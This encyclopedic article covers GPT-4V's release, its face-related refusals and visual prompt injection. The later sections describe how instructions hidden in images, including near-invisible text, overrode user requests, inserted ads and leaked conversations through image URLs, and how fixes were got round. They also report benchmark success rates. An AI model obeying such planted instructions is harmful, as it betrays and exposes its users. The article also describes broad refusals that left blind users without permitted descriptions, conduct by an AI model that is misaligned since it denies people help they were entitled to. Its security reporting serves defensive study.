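# GPT-4V: the delayed release of GPT-4's image input, instructions hidden in images, and tests of visual reasoning

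## What GPT-4V was and how it reached users

GPT-4V, short for "GPT-4 with vision", was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Most people used GPT-4 by typing to it. With GPT-4V they could add a photograph, a chart or a screenshot, and the model answered in text. This made it multimodal, meaning that it handled more than one kind of input. OpenAI's credits page for the project, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), applies the name to the technology that adds vision to GPT-4.

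OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and began offering image input in ChatGPT on 25 September. Later arguments about GPT-4V concerned its refusals to name people in photos, prompt injection attacks, in which text inside an image redirected the model, and its results on abstract grid puzzles such as those in ARC.

### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a complete request, made up of a three-panel picture from Reddit and a question asking what was funny about it, panel by panel. The picture shows a smartphone with a large blue connector in its charging port, the package of a "Lightning Cable" adapter, and a close-up of the connector. GPT-4 replied with a short description of each panel. It identified the large connector as VGA, a 15-pin plug for computer monitors, and the small one at its end as Lightning, which charges iPhones. It attributed the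 humor to the absurdity of plugging a big, outdated connector into a small, modern phone.

The question mentioned neither phones nor cables. Answering it well required identifying the objects in the picture, knowing that VGA is old, and explaining why the combination is odd. An ordinary image classifier would have returned a label such as "smartphone". Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, chief technology officer of Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, made a similar point in *Be My Eyes*, OpenAI's promotional page about the partnership. He said basic recognition apps "only tell you what's in front of you" and cannot discuss whether an object on the ground is a tripping hazard.

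A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the question and the part of the answer it has already written. With image input, the probabilities also depend on the picture. Once GPT-4 had written "Panel 1: A", for example, the most likely next word depended on what the first panel showed.

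Systems differ in how they convert images into a form the language model can use. In Flamingo, which DeepMind described in 2022, a separate vision network turns the image into lists of numbers, which the language model uses as it generates text. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4V worked in a similar way.

GPT-4V accepted text alone, a single image with or without text, or several images interleaved with text, according to *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), a long catalogue of trials with the model by Zhengyuan Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research. The text could be an instruction ("describe the image") or a question. OpenAI reported that the usual prompting techniques for language models, such as putting a few solved examples in the prompt or asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, worked about as well with images as with text.

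OpenAI chose the VGA example for publication, so it shows that the model could give such an answer but is weak evidence of how often it would.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives most of the public account of the model's training in one paragraph. A system card is a developer's document on a system's safety tests, known limits and safeguards, and OpenAI published this one the day it released GPT-4V in ChatGPT. According to the card, training finished in 2022. The model first learned next-word prediction from a large collection of text and images, which OpenAI took from the internet and from licensed sources. OpenAI then trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.

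OpenAI added that GPT-4 and GPT-4V went through the same training process. By this account, the original training included images, and the model could use them before GPT-4's launch. The card does not give the proportion of images to text or explain how a model that predicts words learns from pictures, though the obvious possibility is that it learned from captions and the text around images on web pages.

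OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, attributed the model's capabilities mainly to the first stage of training. RLHF steered the model but did not improve its exam results, and without active effort it made them worse. After the first stage alone, GPT-4 needed careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture beyond stating in the technical report that it is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It also withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI's credits page lists eight people under "architecture research" but does not say what they designed.

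Outsiders could study GPT-4V only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, which affects nearly everything they have concluded about it. If the model misdescribed a diagram, they had no direct way to tell whether it had missed a detail or had detected it and reasoned badly.

### The announcement of 14 March 2023

On launch day, OpenAI opened GPT-4's text input to ChatGPT's paying subscribers, and to developers through a waiting list. It demonstrated image input but did not release it, calling the feature "a research preview and not publicly available".

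The announcement also reported scores on a few academic image tests, which show where the model stood in 2023. GPT-4V scored 77.2% on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. It scored 88.4% on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, and 78.5% on ChartQA, which asks about charts. OpenAI gave the model no solved examples for the first two tests, but for ChartQA it supplied four and had the model reason in writing.

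Labelbox, a data-labelling company, reproduced OpenAI's table comparing GPT-4V's scores with earlier records. On VQAv2, a test of questions about everyday photographs, the best previous result from a general model given a few examples in its prompt was Flamingo's 67.6%. PaLI-17B, a Google model with training specific to the test, had reached 84.3%. GPT-4V scored well above Flamingo but below PaLI-17B.

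GPT-4V led other general models only briefly. In December, *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its own multimodal models, compared the same GPT-4V figures with those of Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family. Gemini Ultra scored 77.8% on VQAv2, 90.9% on DocVQA and 80.8% on ChartQA. The margins were narrow, and Google was evaluating its own model, but GPT-4V no longer had the best score among general models on any of the three.

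OpenAI also ran GPT-4 on exams for humans, once with vision and once without, which gives a rough idea of how much the pictures helped. The two scores were identical on 25 of the 34 exams and tests listed, unsurprisingly, since many of them contain few or no pictures. The clearest gain was on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, where vision raised the score from 157 to 163 out of 170, or from about the 62nd percentile of test takers to about the 80th. Some of the differences are probably noise, though. The GRE verbal score also rose, from 165 to 169, even though pictures seem unlikely to help there, and on AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, the version with vision scored lower, at 30 points against 36.

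### From one partner to the developer API

Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, was the only partner OpenAI named in March. One OpenAI page dates the first trial, among a small group of Be My Eyes employees, to early February, but the system card dates early access from March.

Image input came next to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which already ran on GPT-4. Microsoft first tested it with a small percentage of Bing's users, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat makes Visual Search feature available for all users* (2023). On 18 July, Microsoft's *Furthering our AI ambitions* (Mehdi and Spataro, 2023) announced a broad rollout on desktop and in the Bing mobile app. The feature, Visual Search in Chat, used GPT-4 and let "anyone upload images" and ask about them. Microsoft's version for businesses was to get it later. Members of the public could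 therefore use GPT-4's image input almost ten weeks before OpenAI released it to ChatGPT subscribers in September.

OpenAI meanwhile ran its own trial, the developer alpha, which gave more than a thousand testers access over three months. OpenAI analysed samples of their traffic from July and August to learn how people used the model. In a fifth of the sampled prompts, testers asked for a general explanation or description, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" In others, they asked for a medical diagnosis or treatment advice.

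Before the wider release, OpenAI also commissioned outside experts, some with medical training, to red team the model, which means trying to make it fail or cause harm so that the developer learns of problems first. They found that the model sometimes merged two nearby pieces of text in a scientific diagram into a term that does not exist. It also missed mathematical symbols and gave different answers to the same question about a medical scan. When the testers showed it state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first, in both orders they tried.

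OpenAI relied on refusals to handle requests that it did not want the model to fulfil. A refusal could come from the model's training or from a filter. Images make this harder because a harmless sentence and a harmless image can together make a harmful request. OpenAI built training examples for that case from text requests it already had. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each request, OpenAI replaced each phrase with an image from the web (such as a picture of a knife for "kill"), and human reviewers removed the poor substitutions. After training on such data, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI wrote both the training data and the test, so the figure is a weak guide to how the model would respond to new requests that other people invent.

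The broad release began on 25 September 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) promised image input within two weeks to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan for individuals, and to ChatGPT Enterprise customers, with developers to follow "soon after". Image input covered all platforms, and mobile app users could draw on a picture to point at part of it. OpenAI warned that the model transcribed English well but did poorly with some other languages, especially those in non-roman scripts. The announcement attributed image understanding to "multimodal GPT-3.5 and GPT-4", so GPT-4V may not have handled every picture people uploaded.

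Developers got access to GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on 6 November 2023, at OpenAI's developer conference (OpenAI, *New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023). They used it through the API, the interface by which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, under the name gpt-4-vision-preview. GPT-4 Turbo was a newer model than the one announced in March. OpenAI described it as more capable, with knowledge of events up to April 2023, months after the original had finished training. The label "GPT-4V" therefore covers at least two models, and a researcher who tested "GPT-4V" in ChatGPT in early October 2023 may have been testing a different model from one who used the new API that December.

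### Replacement and retirement

In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and sound. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of model retirements, the company told developers on 6 June 2024 to move to GPT-4o from gpt-4-vision-preview, the API version of GPT-4V. It shut the older model down on 6 December, thirteen months after releasing it. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which also took images, stayed in the API.

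OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to a release note that a user quoted in *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Developers kept their access, as Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture* reported at the time. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to shut down in the API on 23 October 2026. GPT-4 left the API that day, and OpenAI's November list of pending retirements includes neither model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and the remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027.

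OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. Everyone else can no longer rerun 2023 experiments on GPT-4V and has to rely on what testers recorded at the time.

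## Why the release waited: chips, faces and privacy

In the summer of 2023, the press reported two explanations for the six-month wait between OpenAI's demonstration of image input and its release in ChatGPT. One was a shortage of chips, an explanation that rests on a developer's notes from a private meeting. The other was worry about what the model might do with photos of people, which an OpenAI researcher discussed on the record.

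### The chip shortage

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met about 20 developers and startup founders in London. One of them, Raza Habib of the AI company Humanloop, published notes on the meeting. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023) described the company as "extremely GPU-limited", meaning short of the chips (graphics processing units) that run large language models. According to the notes, the shortage made OpenAI's API slow and unreliable, and held back longer prompts, custom training for developers, and private copies of the model, which required an upfront commitment of $100,000. Image input was planned for 2024 because OpenAI could not offer it to everyone until it had more GPUs.

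The post soon disappeared. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune's *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* that OpenAI had asked for the post's removal, according to a note on the page. Neither OpenAI nor Habib immediately responded to Fortune's questions. The account is therefore second-hand, though a company might want notes of a private meeting taken down even if they were accurate. Some coverage made the forecast sound firmer than it was. The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* ran the heading "Multimodality won't arrive until 2024", but Habib had called the roadmap "provisional", and it covered only the API.

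Image input reached both ChatGPT subscribers and developers before the end of 2023, earlier than Altman had forecast. The chip shortage evidently delayed it less than he expected, but may still have been real in May. OpenAI could have obtained more chips after that, or moved some from other work. It could also have made the model cheaper to run, which was its top priority in Habib's notes. That last explanation fits the API release fairly well, since developers got image input with the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

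Computing capacity still affected the rollout in September. Be My Eyes admitted its users in batches of 10,000 to avoid overloading the servers, according to Joe Lonergan, who covered the launch for the Irish charity Vision Ireland.

Competition may also help explain why OpenAI found the capacity sooner than planned. That September, Jon Victor of The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that Google had given a small group of companies access to Gemini and that OpenAI was hurrying to release image input first.

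### The worry about faces

The New York Times reported the second explanation in July 2023, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model could mainly name public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Altman but no other OpenAI employees. The model was less comprehensive than Clearview AI and PimEyes, which are built to find faces on the internet. Agarwal also warned that the model might make up a name when shown someone "on the threshold of being famous".

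The law was a further concern, because Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, including faceprints (sets of measurements that can identify a face). OpenAI and Microsoft already faced a suit under the Illinois law before ChatGPT had image input, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities*. OpenAI also feared that the model would comment on people's gender or emotional state. Agarwal told the Times that the company was working out how to handle such problems before a wide release.

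Microsoft's Bing offered image input to the public in July, so neither problem made a release impossible. Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, had the computing power for a public release, and a crude fix for faces existed by then. Some early users got a message that a "privacy blur" was hiding faces.

OpenAI probably offered so little access in the spring because it was short of chips. The work on faces probably took up part of the summer, since OpenAI was still studying July and August traffic from its developer trial to see how often people asked the model to identify someone. No public document shows how much each cause contributed to the delay.

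### The Be My Eyes pilot

Be My Eyes used GPT-4V in a feature called Be My AI, which describes photos that blind users take or already have on their phones. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August 2023, according to OpenAI's system card. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day, or about one and a half each. Lonergan gives a higher average of five or six uses a day, which may count only active users or include follow-up questions.

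One early tester was Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in Wellington, New Zealand. In a hotel bathroom, Mosen used one photo to find out which dispenser held shampoo, which conditioner and which shower gel. To a social media caption that read "woman with blond hair looking happy", the model added that the woman wore a dark blue shirt and was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and Mosen could then ask about her shoes.

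The model also described buttons that did not exist on Mosen's remote control and, for another tester, an item that was not on a menu. Errors like these are hard for a blind user to catch, particularly when the description sounds confident. Be My Eyes told testers not to rely on the feature to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street, and it let them switch to a human volunteer at any point. According to OpenAI, the errors became rarer and less severe during the pilot.

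By July the app had stopped describing faces to Mosen, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen objected that a blind person should have the same information as a sighted one. In September the app suddenly began describing faces again, according to Peggy Kern, a tester who sent a voice message to Mosen's podcast, Living Blindfully. A few days later it refused every photo with a person in it, including a selfie Kern had taken to check an outfit, and would not describe even the background.

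Users were furious, and many blamed Be My Eyes. On 18 September the company publicly sided with them in a statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It wanted "basic facial and human descriptions" restored, but said that identifying people raised legal questions that would take longer to settle. Descriptions returned the next day, according to David Redmond, who followed the dispute for Vision Ireland. The company's chief executive would confirm only that the feature was working.

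Hans Jørgen Wiberg, the founder of Be My Eyes, later explained that the company had blocked the feature in Illinois. Lonergan reported that Wiberg called this imperfect and hoped to persuade the state's politicians to change the law. Be My Eyes (2024) instead credited feedback from 19,000 blind testers with convincing OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of faces. Both accounts can be true. The testers gave OpenAI a reason to change its policy, and the Illinois block lowered the legal risk of doing so, though it left blind people in that state without the feature.

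### Access and privacy

The case for access is that sighted people already get this information by looking. Be My Eyes argued that without descriptions of faces, blind people could not easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. One tester valued descriptions of relatives who had died. On Living Blindfully, a listener named Kevin called the restriction paternalistic, saying that blind people are as capable as anyone of handling sensitive information with discretion. He worried that companies would use the same reasoning to withhold descriptions of nudity, and suggested protecting privacy by not keeping the images for long. The argument is strongest in a case like Kern's, where the user is the only person in the photo.

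The case for privacy starts with the other people in the photo, who have not agreed to let a company analyse their faces. Be My AI sends the photo to OpenAI and stores the description for 30 days by default, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, whereas a glance leaves no record. The app had already given Redmond someone's name without being asked. A wrong name could also do harm, for instance if a user mistook a stranger for a friend. The model that served blind users was also going to serve everyone else, and if it named faces for anyone who asked, a stalker could use it as easily as a blind person. Limiting the ability to blind users would require a way to check who was blind.

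Redmond compared the dispute to a blind passenger's right to bring a guide dog into a taxi even if the driver objects. Society has not yet decided whether a blind person's interest in faces should likewise override other people's objections. The comparison is imperfect because the driver knows the dog is there, while a person in a photo may never learn that software has analysed it.

Much of this conflict goes away if the model describes people without identifying them. Hair, clothing and expression cover most of what the testers asked for, and naming strangers threatens privacy most. But sighted people also recognise their friends, and a description alone does not let a blind person do this. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to make this possible for blind users someday.

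Descriptions can also cause problems. When Redmond jokingly asked whether "this young gentleman, David" was a fine specimen of a man, the app replied that he was well presented and had "a pleasant demeanor". Blind users cannot check such a judgment themselves. In *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*, an article on people who use these tools to judge their own looks, the psychologist Helena Lewis-Smith warns that users can end up comparing themselves with an AI's idea of a perfect version of them.

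### How OpenAI tested the model on people

At launch, OpenAI had the model refuse to identify people in photos, say whether two photos showed the same person, or state sensitive traits such as age or race. It also had the model refuse to make ungrounded inferences about people, which are conclusions that neither the image nor the text supports. OpenAI's card includes examples of questions that ask for such inferences, such as "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?"

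To test whether the model could identify people, OpenAI used public sets of celebrity photos, photos of members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees, who stood in for private and semi-private people. In some tests, the model had to use a reference photo to find the same person among other pictures. In others, it had to name a famous person from a single image. After the safety work, the model refused more than 98% of identification requests, and OpenAI reported that it had reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

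OpenAI gave the model five possible answers in its accuracy tests, so random guessing would score about 20%. The 0% score therefore suggests that the model was declining to answer, and is poor evidence that it could no longer recognise anyone.

OpenAI also tested how well the model judged race, gender and age from public collections of face photos, and found similar accuracy across groups. It still had the model refuse most such questions, because even a tool that is equally accurate for all groups can do harm, depending on how people use it.

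The work on ungrounded inferences began with outside testers. When they asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her weight and body positivity. OpenAI used examples from such sessions as training data, pairing questions like "What is this person's personality type?" with short refusals. In the final test, the model refused all requests for ungrounded inferences, but only half of those refusals had the brief style OpenAI wanted.

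These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the card does not give the number of images or prompts behind them. More importantly, they measure only whether the model refused when it should have. A model that refused every question about a person would score 100% on both refusal tests and be useless to Kern. The card has no figure for how often the model turned down harmless questions. Some of the refusals it describes would affect legitimate uses. A blind person sorting family photos, for example, might want to know whether two of them show the same cousin. OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect" and listed questions it had not settled, including whether a model should identify a public figure such as Alan Turing and whether blind users should get special consideration.

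Outside testers mostly found the model unreliable in medicine and chemistry. On medical scans, it could confuse left and right. By convention, the right side of a scan shows the patient's left, and a mistake about this could lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI judged the model unfit for any medical use. In chemistry, it gave flawed instructions for making isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. It misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their molecules, though it sometimes recognised poisonous mushrooms correctly. These errors made the model less useful for making drugs, but also more dangerous to rely on when deciding whether a mushroom was safe to eat.

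### Faces on phones and glasses by 2026

In August 2026, Be My Eyes still stated on its help page for Be My AI that the feature could describe pictures with faces but could not identify the people or give detailed information about them. The page also still listed Illinois as an exception. Be My Eyes probably wrote that passage around 2023, because it calls the state's 2008 biometric law "15-year old", so it is weak evidence that the Illinois exception still applies. The company says that its descriptions do not break the law, but that it is being cautious because past lawsuits have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

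Courts have since given that position some support. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) describes a case in which a federal appeals court dismissed a man's claim against Meta because the company could not have used its scan of his face to identify him. By that reasoning, a tool that only describes strangers has a good defence. GPT-4V's position would have been less clear, since it could recognise some famous people and OpenAI had trained it not to name them. But Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers* reports that suits under the Illinois law increasingly target AI tools, often on the theory that software extracted biometric information from ordinary audio or video.

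Camera glasses have made the question more pressing, because the wearer need not hold up a phone. In June 2026 WIRED found code in the app for Meta's glasses for an unreleased feature called NameTag, which appeared designed to identify people in view of the camera. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, noted that the feature did not appear to be switched on and that Meta said it was only exploring the technology, although parts of the code dated from January. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that the app was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), writing in *VICTORY* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited public pressure for the removal.

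*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent published that August for a system, such as a pair of glasses, that would recognise people's faces and edit clips of them into a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. The patent is another sign of Meta's interest in the idea, but companies patent many things they never sell.

Blind users of Meta's glasses have another way to find out who is in front of them. In March 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that they could call a group of trusted friends and family by voice. A friend or relative who answers can tell them who has just walked in, without face-recognition software.

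## Instructions hidden in images

GPT-4V could read text in images and sometimes followed instructions it found there. Someone else could therefore use an image to give the model instructions without the user's knowledge. Within three weeks of the broad release in September 2023, testers had used such images to override a user's request, leak a conversation and insert an advertisement into a reply.

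### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to break its own rules, and any harm usually falls on someone else. In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user, who is the victim. Researchers call the attack visual prompt injection when the instructions are in an image.

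The same words can be a normal request or a prompt injection attack, depending on who wrote them. For example, a recruiter drafting a report might type "recommend this candidate", or a candidate might hide that sentence in a CV.

Some developers use the term "prompt injection" more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions, which it calls "direct" prompt injection, and calls the third-party kind "indirect". The October 2023 demonstrations all involved the indirect kind.

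Researchers already knew the attack from text. In July 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues extended it to images and sounds in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Using LLaVA and PandaGPT, two small open models whose internals they could inspect, they searched for changes to an image or sound that made the model reply with text they had chosen. One altered image made PandaGPT produce a phishing message. Another made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation, though it could still answer questions about the image. The effect lasted because LLaVA's first reply contained the injected instruction, and that reply was part of its input on every later turn.

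These were proofs of concept without success rates, and a user could see the pirate instruction in the model's first reply. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can reach a chatbot that has no internet access, because the user may upload the attacker's picture. They also found that writing an instruction on a picture did not work on LLaVA or PandaGPT, but might work on a model trained to read text in images. Both points soon applied to GPT-4V. It read English text well, so an attacker could write the instruction on a picture and needed no access to the model's internals.

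### Three demonstrations in October 2023

On 14 October 2023, the software developer Simon Willison collected three demonstrations by other people in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (2023).

Meet Patel uploaded a white image with black text and asked GPT-4V to describe it. The text was an instruction to stop describing the image and say hello. GPT-4V replied "Hello." This showed that words in a picture could override the user's typed request. It was a mild case, since the picture contained only the instruction and anyone could read it.

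Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that the same weakness could leak private data from a conversation to an outsider, which security researchers call exfiltration. In a video, Rehberger began with part of a private conversation and then uploaded a cartoon of a robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. GPT-4V followed them and wrote a link to a picture on Rehberger's server, with a summary of the conversation in the link's address. ChatGPT automatically tried to display the picture, without the user clicking on anything. Loading a picture sends its full address to the server that hosts it, so the summary arrived in Rehberger's logs.

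Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked, "What does this say?" GPT-4V replied that it didn't know, and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora was having a 10% off sale. The square contained off-white text instructing the model to say exactly this. Users therefore could not rely on checking an image by eye before uploading it. The model's claim not to know was also false, since it had read the text. Daniel Feldman demonstrated a similar attack with an image of a CV, which employers routinely receive from strangers.

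All three people attacked their own sessions. Their single successes show that the attacks were possible and easy to make, but are little evidence of how often they worked.

### The leak and its repair

Rehberger's demonstration worked because GPT-4V obeyed text in a picture and ChatGPT loaded pictures from whatever address the model wrote. Rehberger had reported the image-loading fault to OpenAI months earlier, in early April, and Roman Samoilenko had described it publicly by the middle of that month, as Willison noted in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023). Samoilenko's attack needed no image input because it added hidden instructions to text that a user copied from a website and pasted into ChatGPT.

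Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same fault, and Microsoft blocked such pictures in May 2023. OpenAI did not fix it until December, almost three months after it began releasing image input in ChatGPT, and then only partly. ChatGPT's web app began asking an OpenAI server whether an address was safe before loading a picture from it. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine still loaded, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Rehberger's blog. That was enough to leak short pieces of text slowly. The iPhone app had no check. In a note of 21 December 2023 with the same title, Willison found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not simply blocked all pictures from outside sites.

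Researchers kept finding ways around the check. Rehberger reported several to OpenAI in October 2024, and later wrote that the underlying problem "keeps coming back to bite ChatGPT" (Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*). By then, an attacker could also access a user's earlier chats. In 2025 the security company Tenable published an advisory on another way around the check, which was still unresolved at the time.

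OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained the new design the following January in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to conversations, so a new address built from a user's private data should not be in its index. If the address is missing, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

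OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but a trusted site can redirect visitors to an untrusted one. A strict list would also block many legitimate pages, and OpenAI worried that people who saw frequent false alarms would start clicking through warnings without reading them.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the new design a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of information could still leak through addresses that were already public, and OpenAI's developers might forget to add the check to a new product. The design also limits only what an attacker can take out of a conversation, so an attacker can still use an image to give the model instructions.

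### Why the launch safeguards missed the attacks

OpenAI had prepared for harmful text in images, but it expected the user to be the attacker. Before the release, it turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, because a filter that scans typed messages cannot detect words in a picture. OpenAI reported that the model and its refusal system together refused 100% of the requests in one set of these screenshots. For everyday use, it added a text-recognition tool that extracted any words from an uploaded image, and it scored those words for harmful content as it did typed messages. This was meant to catch users who, for example, put a question about building a bomb into a picture to get past the text filter.

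Such a filter would have detected nothing harmful in the October images. A greeting and a cosmetics sale are innocent subjects, and many users ask for summaries of their own conversations. The instructions were harmful because they came from someone else and went against what the user wanted, and a score based on the words alone cannot measure either. OpenAI's card describes no test in which someone other than the user had written the text in the image.

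OpenAI could have blocked every image that contained an instruction, but this would have broken ordinary uses of the model. A student might photograph a worksheet and ask for help following its directions. Mobile app users who drew an arrow on a picture might also write a note beside it.

### Whose instructions should a model follow?

Willison argued that language models are "gullible" because their only information comes from their training and what people give them, and they follow the instructions they find there, in whatever form they appear. Developers cannot simply train models to stop following instructions, because models need to follow them to be useful. The models would have to separate good instructions from bad ones, which Willison called "currently intractable".

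But people judge instructions by their source every day. A clerk who opens a letter demanding immediate payment knows that it did not come from the boss. Developers have tried to train models to make similar distinctions by marking which parts of the input come from the developer, the user or an outside tool, and teaching the model to give each a different level of authority. This has worked well against users who try to override a developer's instructions. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of such attempts.

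It works less well for an uploaded picture, because the label on the message identifies the user who sent the picture, even if a stranger wrote the words in it.

Knowing who wrote an instruction would not always tell a model whether to follow it, because some instructions from strangers should be obeyed. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "TURN RIGHT" sign in front of a self-driving car. The sign might direct traffic around a roadblock, point to a car park the passenger does not want, or lead the car off a cliff. The words are the same in each case, so the correct response depends on the rest of the scene.

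Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on image editing and household robot tasks. Some pictures contained helpful signs, such as a warning that a microwave was out of order, and others contained misleading ones. The models often read the signs correctly but ignored them when planning what to do. Models with better spatial understanding were more likely to act on signs, but they followed harmful signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences made the models much less useful, because the models then ignored legitimate warnings too.

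Chang and colleagues then built a defence in which one part of the system interprets the scene and another decides what to do. It kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. They designed both the defence and the test, and their main evaluation used only 350 cases. Still, the result counts against the strongest reading of Willison's argument, because a system can often, though not always, use context to tell which instructions to follow.

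### How well the attacks work in 2026

By 2026, the leading commercial models no longer obeyed any instruction placed in a picture, despite what the demonstrations of 2023 might suggest. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested image attacks on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the attacker controlled only the picture. The attacker tried to make the model either reveal personal information it had been told to protect or issue a harmful tool call (a command to other software). A tool call counted as a success only if every detail was correct.

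The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. On the commercial models, four earlier kinds of attack had success rates of at most 18% for harmful tool calls and at most 1% for extracting personal information. Chen and colleagues' attack made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 issue the harmful tool call in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. It extracted personal information from all three models in at least 90% of cases.

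Much of this advantage came from repeated attempts, because Chen and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 per case. With a single attempt and no tuning, a basic version of their attack succeeded in only 6% of cases on GPT-5.5, slightly less than the best earlier method's 9%. But a real attacker could make the failed attempts in private and show the victim only the picture that worked. The attacker also would not need to know the user's exact question. The tuned instructions still succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro when the researchers moved them to other documents and questions.

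Goodside's trick of hiding text in the background had become less reliable. When the text nearly matched the color of the page, the success rate for tool calls fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but was still 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Adding pictures also made text attacks more effective. In a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on its owner's computer, text messages alone never made GPT-5.5 overwrite the agent's settings files, but a text message combined with a picture did so in 90% of cases. Chen and colleagues also used one of these combinations of text and picture to make a real OpenClaw agent run a malicious script.

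They tried several simple defences against the tool-call attack. The table gives the attack success rate with some of them in place.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Blurring the image by lowering its resolution | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Also supplying the image's text separately, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

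None of these defences worked well on all three models. The figures probably overstate how well they work, because Chen and colleagues had prepared the pictures for undefended models, and an attacker who knew about a defence could adapt to it. Blurring would presumably also make small print harder to read, which is a drawback for a model that people use on documents.

Developers report much lower figures for their newest models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of about 1,800 known attacks on agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a 1.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

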